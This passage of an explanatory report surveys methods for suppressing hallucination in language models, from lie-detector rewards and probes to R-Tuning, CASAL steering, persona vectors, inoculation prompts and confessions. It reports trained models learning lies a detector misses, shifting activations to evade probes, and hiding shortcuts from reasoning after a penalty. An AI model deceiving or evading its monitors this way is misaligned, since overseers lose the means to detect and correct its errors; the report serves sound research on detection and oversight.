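In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) varied a detector's sensitivity in an experiment on lies about information in the model's instructions. In one example, the model is told that an app recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. An undetected lie earned 2 points, a truthful answer 1 and a detected lie −1.

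A randomly chosen lie would earn 2 − 3s points on average, where s is the detector's sensitivity (the share of lies it catches), so lying should be the better strategy only when the detector catches fewer than a third of lies. Yet models trained with GRPO lied in over 85% of their responses once sensitivity fell below about 75%. At 70% sensitivity, a randomly chosen lie would have lost 0.1 points on average. The models must have found lies that the detector was especially likely to miss, which an average sensitivity doesn't reveal.

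At 95% sensitivity, only 8% of the trained model's responses were lies. DPO, which trained the model on a fixed set of answer pairs, kept lies below 25% at realistic sensitivities, probably because the model couldn't try new lies and see which ones passed. DPO doesn't guarantee this protection, because the pairs can also come from the model's own answers and verdicts, as they did when Zhou used it.

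A strong KL anchor helped too. At a detector sensitivity of about 70%, tightening the anchor brought the lying rate towards zero. With a loose anchor, about 90% of responses were undetected lies, and at the loosest setting they all followed a template that began "[Responding with caution] Initial reports suggest". This safeguard may work less well against hallucination, because the anchor in the experiment pulled the model towards an honest starting version, whereas a developer training against hallucination starts with a model that already hallucinates.

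After the original judging model failed in the biography task, Wong and colleagues used a more capable one, lowered the score at which it flagged an answer, and replaced hard training examples with easier ones. Hallucination fell by 86.2% compared with training without a detector. The better judge and the lower cutoff mattered most. Similar changes reduced hallucination by only 9% when the detector was a probe.

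A lower cutoff catches more hallucinations but also flags more correct answers, so a smaller penalty weight λ is appropriate if the model can abstain. Wong and colleagues found that stronger penalties suppressed cheating better but also gave models more incentive to evade a probe. At the strongest setting, 40% of runs ended with a model that wrote almost only incorrect programs, because the probe gave these programs low scores. Raising λ to make up for a weak detector can therefore weaken the detector further.

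Developers can drop flagged answers from training instead of penalising them. When the detector was a probe, this stopped the shift in activations, although models could still use errors that the probe had always missed. Under the reward at the start of this section, dropping flagged answers would not teach a model to abstain, because every remaining answer would earn 1 and every abstention 0.

Running the probe on a frozen copy of the model, as Prasad and colleagues did, also prevents the shift in activations. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026), which trains a model to generate tasks, uses the same safeguard but identifies another way an accurate probe can fail. If the probe gives nearly the same score to everything the current model writes, the model can learn almost nothing from those scores.

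### Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning

A penalty can also remove the evidence of a problem without removing the problem. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (scoring well without doing the task properly) was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The finding concerns shortcuts rather than hallucination.

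Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often related terms appeared in the reasoning, fell by 61%. But signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts rose in proportion to those signs, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the scoring procedure had no access to the reasoning, discussion of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop.

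*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives this as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Something similar could happen with guesses. If a model writes "I'm not sure of this date" in its reasoning and then states the date flatly, penalising the reasoning might remove the admission but not the guess. The developer would also lose a clue for detecting the guess. We can't tell from Google's run how large this effect would be for hallucination.

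### Checking the detector during training

A held-out detector, one that plays no part in the reward, can reveal that a model is learning to satisfy the training detector instead of giving better answers. It is most useful if its mistakes differ from those of the training detector. In the programming task, the accuracy of the judge used in training fell by 43%, and that of three judges held out of training fell by 30% to 34%. The held-out judges would have shown some of the problem but missed much of it. Zhou instead used an answer key that the judge never saw, which made the gap between the rising pass rate and the flat accuracy obvious. A developer could do the same for hallucination by mixing in questions with known answers and never using those answers as a reward.

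Open-ended answers also need fresh human audits, and these must include answers that the detector did not flag. Suppose a model has written 10,000 answers since the last audit and the detector flagged 800. People check 200 flagged answers and find that 120 are wrong, and check 200 unflagged answers and find that 20 are wrong. Scaled up, this gives 480 wrong answers among those flagged and 920 among the rest. The developer can now re-estimate both rates:

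s = 480 / (480 + 920) ≈ 34%

f = 320 / (320 + 8,280) ≈ 3.7%

At λ = 3, the model should answer whenever it is more than about 30% confident, and raising that threshold back to 75% would require a penalty of about 7.8. Auditing only the flagged answers would have shown that most flags were right but missed the larger problem.

The estimate is still rough. With 20 wrong answers in a sample of 200, the true error rate among unflagged answers could plausibly be from about 7% to 15%. That puts s between about 26% and 44%, and the threshold between about 4% and 47%. A developer would need a larger sample of unflagged answers before relying on a new penalty.

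Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both of the detector's error rates on the model's own answers at the start and end of training. A model can exploit a flaw within a few hundred steps, so the rates are worth checking in between too. Occasional corrections may not reverse the damage. In experiments by Egashira and colleagues, using a perfect checker every tenth step delayed the harm from some flaws, but preventing a complete collapse required using it every second step. Human audits are too slow for that, so they are better used to decide when to stop training or replace the detector.

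A replacement detector can be trained on the errors that the audits find. Wong and colleagues trained a new probe on cheating answers from three earlier runs, and it suppressed cheating when they repeated those runs and in seven new ones. But in the new runs, the model's activations again shifted in ways that lowered the probe's scores, so the developer would have to keep auditing the replacement too.

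## Can hallucination be suppressed without an explicit reward?

Developers can reduce hallucination without scoring each answer, most directly by teaching a model to decline questions it usually gets wrong. In the best result below, the share of these questions that the model attempted fell by about 30–40%. However, these methods have other settings that serve the same purpose as the error penalty, and developers still have to find out what the model knows.

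### Fine-tuning on refusals

A developer could fine-tune a model on a thousand examples in which the reply is "I don't know". The hard part is choosing questions that the model being trained can't answer. Suppose the developer takes 1,000 questions that a small model got wrong and uses them to train a larger model that can answer 400 of them. The larger model would learn to reply "I don't know" to those 400 questions as well.

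In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) suppressed hallucination without an explicit reward by training a model to say whether it was sure of an answer. They first had the model answer each training question once and compared its answer with the key. They then wrote a training example for each question, containing the correct answer, a prompt asking whether the model was sure, and a reply: "I am sure" if the model had been right, or "I am unsure" if it had been wrong.

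Fine-tuning on replies such as "I am sure" in effect applies the logarithmic score to them. If the model can't tell 100 questions apart and got 70 of them right, it does best by giving "I am sure" a probability of 70%. The training examples fix the answer, so the model can't gain by giving a worse one. In principle, the developer can choose a confidence threshold after training.

Zhang and colleagues measured how well a model's confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones, on a scale where 100 is perfect. On MMLU subjects used in training, the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model scored 68.9 with their method and 51.9 with ordinary fine-tuning. On new subjects in another question set, their method scored higher than ordinary fine-tuning with the 13-billion-parameter model (77.3 against 64.1) but lower with the 7-billion-parameter model (74.6 against 78.1). A 3-billion-parameter model scored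 about 25 on MMLU with either method, the same as random guessing on a four-option exam.

R-Tuning tests the model on each question only once, so some of its labels are wrong. A model guessing at random would get about a quarter of four-option questions right, and R-Tuning would train it to express certainty about those answers. The "unsure" examples still contain the correct answer, so they train the model to state facts it failed to produce when tested, and then to say it is unsure. Zhang and colleagues also tried replacing the answer with a statement of uncertainty.

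Another version samples ten answers to each question and labels the half of the questions with the most varied answers as unsure. Nobody has to grade the model's answers, and this version generally ranked them better. But the choice of one half is arbitrary. If a model can answer 80% of the questions, at least 30 of every 100 examples will teach it to doubt something it knows.

When a model answers from retrieved text, the developer also has to consider the documents, because they may make it wrong to refuse a question that the model should refuse without them. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) applies R-Tuning to such models and chooses between an answer and a refusal based on what the model and its documents can supply together.

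### How a familiar name can switch off a refusal

Refusal training may work partly by adjusting a mechanism that models already have. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examined Claude 3.5 Haiku and found a group of internal signals that is on by default and leads the model to reply that it doesn't have enough information. When a question mentions someone the model knows well, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, a signal for familiar names suppresses that group and the model answers. The model declines when asked about "Michael Batkin", a name it doesn't know.

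The researchers then changed these signals. When they activated the "known answer" signal, or suppressed the "unknown name" or "can't answer" signals, Claude quite consistently claimed that Michael Batkin plays chess. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because changing the signals changed the answer. It shows that the mechanism can cause hallucination, but not that adjusting it would reduce hallucination in ordinary use.

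The same failure can happen without any intervention. If Claude recognises a name but knows nothing else about the person, the familiar-name signal can switch off the refusal. For example, the model might recognise a researcher's name and then invent the title of a paper. This could help explain why Fan and colleagues found that models guessed more often about obscure real things than about invented ones.

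Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found similar signals using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into components that are easier to interpret. The paper's workshop version reports that the researchers could make a model refuse questions about names it knew, or invent facts about names it would otherwise decline to discuss. Turning up the refusal signal for every question would therefore suppress correct answers too.

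Anthropic says its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts. Tracing a prompt of a few dozen words takes a few hours of human effort, so nobody could use the method to check every answer.

### Steering towards an admission of ignorance

Changing a model's activations to alter its behaviour is called steering. Usually the developer adds a vector (a list of numbers) to the activations at one layer:

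new activations = old activations + strength × vector

Steering a model towards the truth has had little success. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) steered seven models, ranging from 117 million to 7 billion parameters, along the direction that a hallucination probe uses to separate false answers from true ones. Steering did not produce factual answers in any of them, even though the probes detected hallucination better than chance in models with over a billion parameters.

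In *Adaptive Activation Cancellation for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Language Models*, Yocam, Vaidyan and colleagues (2026) achieved gains by suppressing activations associated with hallucination while the model was running. With the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA 3, a multiple-choice measure of truthfulness rose by 0.04, but the overlap between the model's written answers and the correct ones rose by only 0.003. They emphasise that the method didn't measurably harm MMLU accuracy or the prediction of ordinary text. However, its effect on written answers was so small that it's unclear whether a version strong enough to be useful would also be harmless.

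A steering vector may be able to make a model abstain even when it can't make the model answer correctly. For example, if the model never learned a stranger's birthday, changing its activations won't supply the date, but the model can still decline to answer.

Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination reduction with CASAL*, steered models towards abstention and then trained the effect into the weights, so that nobody has to steer the finished model. They worked in three steps:

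1. The model answered each question ten times. Questions with at least seven correct answers counted as known, and those with at most three as unknown. The rest were left out of training.
2. The team averaged the activations at the end of the known questions and of the unknown ones, and subtracted one average from the other to get a vector. They added this to the activations for unknown questions to push them towards abstention, and pushed those for known questions the other way.
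3. They trained a single layer to produce these shifted activations by itself.

CASAL's training compares only activations and uses no reward or written refusals, although its first step requires an answer key. It reduced hallucination on short factual questions by about 30–40%, as measured by how often the model attempted questions it didn't know the answer to. With 640 training examples, CASAL did at least as well as ordinary fine-tuning, DPO and GRPO did with 12,800.

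The table shows the side effects on known questions from two of the question sets, PopQA and TriviaQA. Fine-tuning and CASAL used the same labels for known and unknown questions.

| | PopQA refused | PopQA accuracy | TriviaQA refused | TriviaQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 18.2% | 91.1% | 7.9% | 95.8% |
| Fine-tuning | 20.3% | 82.9% | 10.0% | 92.5% |
| DPO | 21.8% | 90.3% | 14.4% | 95.3% |
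| GRPO | 17.5% | 85.8% | 17.8% | 91.7% |
| CASAL | 19.9% | 85.1% | 7.3% | 95.3% |

CASAL barely changed how often the model refused questions it knew. MMLU accuracy stayed at 68.0%, and accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell only from 77.5% to 77.0%. Yang and colleagues conclude that CASAL doesn't degrade performance on known questions, but the PopQA figures suggest it may have made wrong answers more common. Refusals and accuracy add up to more than 100%, so accuracy must cover only the questions the model attempted. On that reading, wrong answers rose from about 7% to 12% of the PopQA questions the model had known, and to about 14% with fine-tuning. These figures are uncertain by around two points each way, so part of the rise could be noise.

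Yang and colleagues also compared CASAL with steering the model as it answers. The two methods reduced hallucination about equally, but CASAL better preserved performance on questions the model could answer.

### Persona vectors

Chen, Arditi and colleagues at Anthropic introduced persona vectors in 2025 to monitor and control character traits in language models. They studied three traits, which were hallucination, evil and sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user too much). Grant, Gillioz and colleagues followed their procedure in *Shifting the Gradient* (2026).

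To get the hallucination vector, the researchers have a model answer questions under two kinds of instruction. One encourages the trait, for example by telling the model to make up a plausible answer when it doesn't know something. The other just tells it to be a helpful assistant. A judging model scores each answer for the trait from 0 to 100, and the researchers keep a pair only if the first answer scores at least 50 and the second below 50. The persona vector is then

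v = average activations in the first group − average activations in the second group

A developer could subtract this vector while the model is answering. The vector could also help screen training data by flagging answers whose activations lie unusually far along it. Less intuitively, a developer could add the vector during fine-tuning on data that contain hallucinations, then remove it. If the vector already supplies the trait, training should build less of it into the weights.

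Grant and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on answers that strongly expressed each trait. They compared this defence with inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction to the training prompts instead of adding a vector to the activations. The scores below are averages on the judge's 0–100 scale.

| Trait | Before training | No defence | Persona vector | Inoculation prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
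| Hallucination | 20.4 | 99.3 | 86.0 | 60.7 |
| Sycophancy | 1.6 | 94.2 | 37.1 | 17.8 |
| Evil | 0.0 | 91.6 | 32.8 | 31.6 |

The persona vector was much less effective against hallucination than against the other two traits, even at more than four times the strength. With Qwen3-4B, it barely reduced the hallucination score, from 99.2 without a defence to 98.5, while inoculation prompts reduced it to 56.3.

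The reason is unclear. Before training, Grant and colleagues measured whether the data would push the model's activations towards a trait or away from it. In Qwen2.5-7B, adding the hallucination vector reversed the push, as the theory requires, but the model still learned to hallucinate. In Qwen3-4B, the data already pushed activations away from the hallucination vector, so there was nothing to reverse. The measurement takes little computation and correctly predicted several results for other traits, but a favourable reading didn't guarantee protection against hallucination.

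Both defences also blocked some harmless learning. When all the training answers were in capital letters, an undefended model wrote 99% of its letters in capitals. This fell to 65% with the persona vector and 40% with inoculation prompts. A company that fine-tuned a model on its own documents with either defence could therefore lose some of what it wanted the model to learn.

Neither inoculation prompts nor training with the persona vector brought hallucination below its starting level. Even with inoculation prompts, Qwen2.5-7B's hallucination score was about three times as high after training as before. Grant and colleagues also further trained models that had already acquired each trait. Using the persona vector reduced every trait except hallucination, while inoculation prompts left all the traits near their starting levels. These methods may therefore limit the damage from bad training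 data, but there is no evidence that they would reduce the hallucinations a model already produces.

### Is the trait the same as factual error?

Grant and colleagues measured the model's readiness to invent details, which isn't the same as being wrong. The instructions that define this trait tell the model to invent facts to appear knowledgeable, to value specificity over accuracy and to create elaborate explanations of unfamiliar people or events. GPT-4.1-mini judged each answer using the question and a description of the trait, but didn't look up any evidence.

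A judge that scores how much a model is making up can recognise invented details without searching if the question concerns something that doesn't exist. It is less useful for real facts. A model that repeats the misconception that knuckle-cracking causes arthritis isn't making anything up, so its false answer could get a low score. A confident guess about an obscure town could get a high score even if it happens to be right.

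A score of 60.7 is the average of the judge's ratings of ten answers to each of only 20 questions, so it doesn't mean that 60.7% of the answers were hallucinated. A developer can use these scores to compare defences, but would need a separate test of factual accuracy to estimate the hallucination rate.

### Inoculation prompting

*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the method with a developer who has Spanish training answers written in capital letters and wants the model to learn only the capitals. Adding "You always speak in Spanish" to every training prompt, then removing it after training, produced a model that answered in English and often used capitals.

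Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its general behavior. Measurements by Grant and colleagues on the evil trait fit this explanation, because the model predicted the training answers better from the start when it had a matching instruction. Unrelated instructions, such as a fact about bananas, gave almost no protection.

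Tan and colleagues used the method against several side effects of fine-tuning, including broadly harmful behaviour that models can pick up from examples of insecure code. The hallucination results in the table come from Grant and colleagues, who picked one of two instructions at random for each training example. The first was to make up a plausible answer rather than admit uncertainty, and the second was to give specific details even if the model had to invent them.

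Fewer distinct instructions give stronger protection. The evil score was 1.7 with one instruction, 31.6 with three and 75.7 with ten. But a single instruction also almost completely stopped the model from learning the capitals. For hallucination, Grant and colleagues chose two instructions because this was the smallest number that preserved at least half of the harmless learning in a preliminary test.

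Their training answers were all chosen to show hallucination, whereas a developer's data might contain 50 invented answers among 1,000 sound ones. If the developer added an instruction to invent facts to every prompt, it would misdescribe most of the answers. Tan and colleagues faced a similar problem with a mixture of Spanish and French answers, and added their instruction only to the prompts with Spanish answers. The model then learned French. Spanish is easy to tell from French, but the developer would need a detector to find the 50 invented answers. With a good enough detector, the developer could also just delete or correct them.

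### Training a model to confess

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a model to report its faults after it has answered. In this confession, the model lists what the answer should have done, assesses whether the answer did so, and notes any uncertainties. A separate model scores the confession only for honesty, and this score never affects the reward for the answer.

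This method uses a reward, but does not reward the model for avoiding hallucination. This is meant to avoid giving the model an incentive to hide faults, like the one Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning created.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke several kinds of misbehaviour, including hallucination. On average across the tests, the model misbehaved and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. This is a share of all cases, so the share of faults that went unconfessed depends on how often the model misbehaved. It would be 11% if the model misbehaved in 40% of cases, and 44% if it misbehaved in 10%. Because the 4.4% is an average over all the tests, it also doesn't show how well confessions reveal hallucination in particular.

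OpenAI found that almost all missed confessions occurred when the model was confused, either because its instructions were ambiguous or because it didn't realise it had made a mistake. This seriously limits the use of confessions against hallucination, because a model might confess that it guessed a birthday but would have no reason to confess a misconception it had learned as fact.

OpenAI states that confessions reveal bad behaviour but don't prevent it. A developer could withhold any answer that the model confesses to having guessed. This would keep some hallucinations from reaching users, but the developer would first need to know how often the model fails to confess and how often it confesses to guessing when its answer is right.

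### What takes the place of the reward

The table compares the methods. The last two columns show what the developer still has to choose and find out.

| Method | Effect on hallucination | Measured cost | Setting that controls caution | Information needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | right answers usually ranked higher | worse ranking in some tests | confidence threshold | whether the model answers each training question correctly |
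| CASAL | 30–40% fewer unknown questions attempted | possibly more errors on known questions | cutoffs for known and unknown, steering strength | ten marked answers per question |
| Persona vector during training | score of 86.0 instead of 99.3 | less harmless learning | steering strength | answers judged for the trait |
| Inoculation prompts | score of 60.7 instead of 99.3 | still less harmless learning | number and wording of instructions | which training data contain hallucinations |
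| Confessions | none directly; reveals some faults | not a direct change to answers | which confessed answers to withhold | how often confessions are wrong |

CASAL's training labels imply a penalty for errors, even though the developer never sets one explicitly. The method trains the model to answer questions it gets right at least 70% of the time and to abstain on those it gets right at most 30% of the time. By Chow's rule, a threshold between 30% and 70% corresponds to an error penalty λ between about 0.4 and 2.3.

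A medical service that used a 95% threshold would need different labels, based on more than ten answers per question. A model with an 80% chance of answering a question correctly would still get all ten answers right about 11% of the time, so some questions below the threshold would count as known.

The developer also has to know how often users ask questions the model can't answer. Suppose refusal training prevents 35% of the model's wrong answers to such questions, but makes the model refuse 2% of the questions it would have answered correctly. If the model can't answer 30 of every 100 questions and used to attempt them all, training prevents 10.5 wrong answers and loses 1.4 correct ones. If it can answer all but 2 of every 100, training prevents 0.7 wrong answers and loses about 2 correct ones. In that case, training is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does at least 2.8 times as much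 harm as a correct answer does good.
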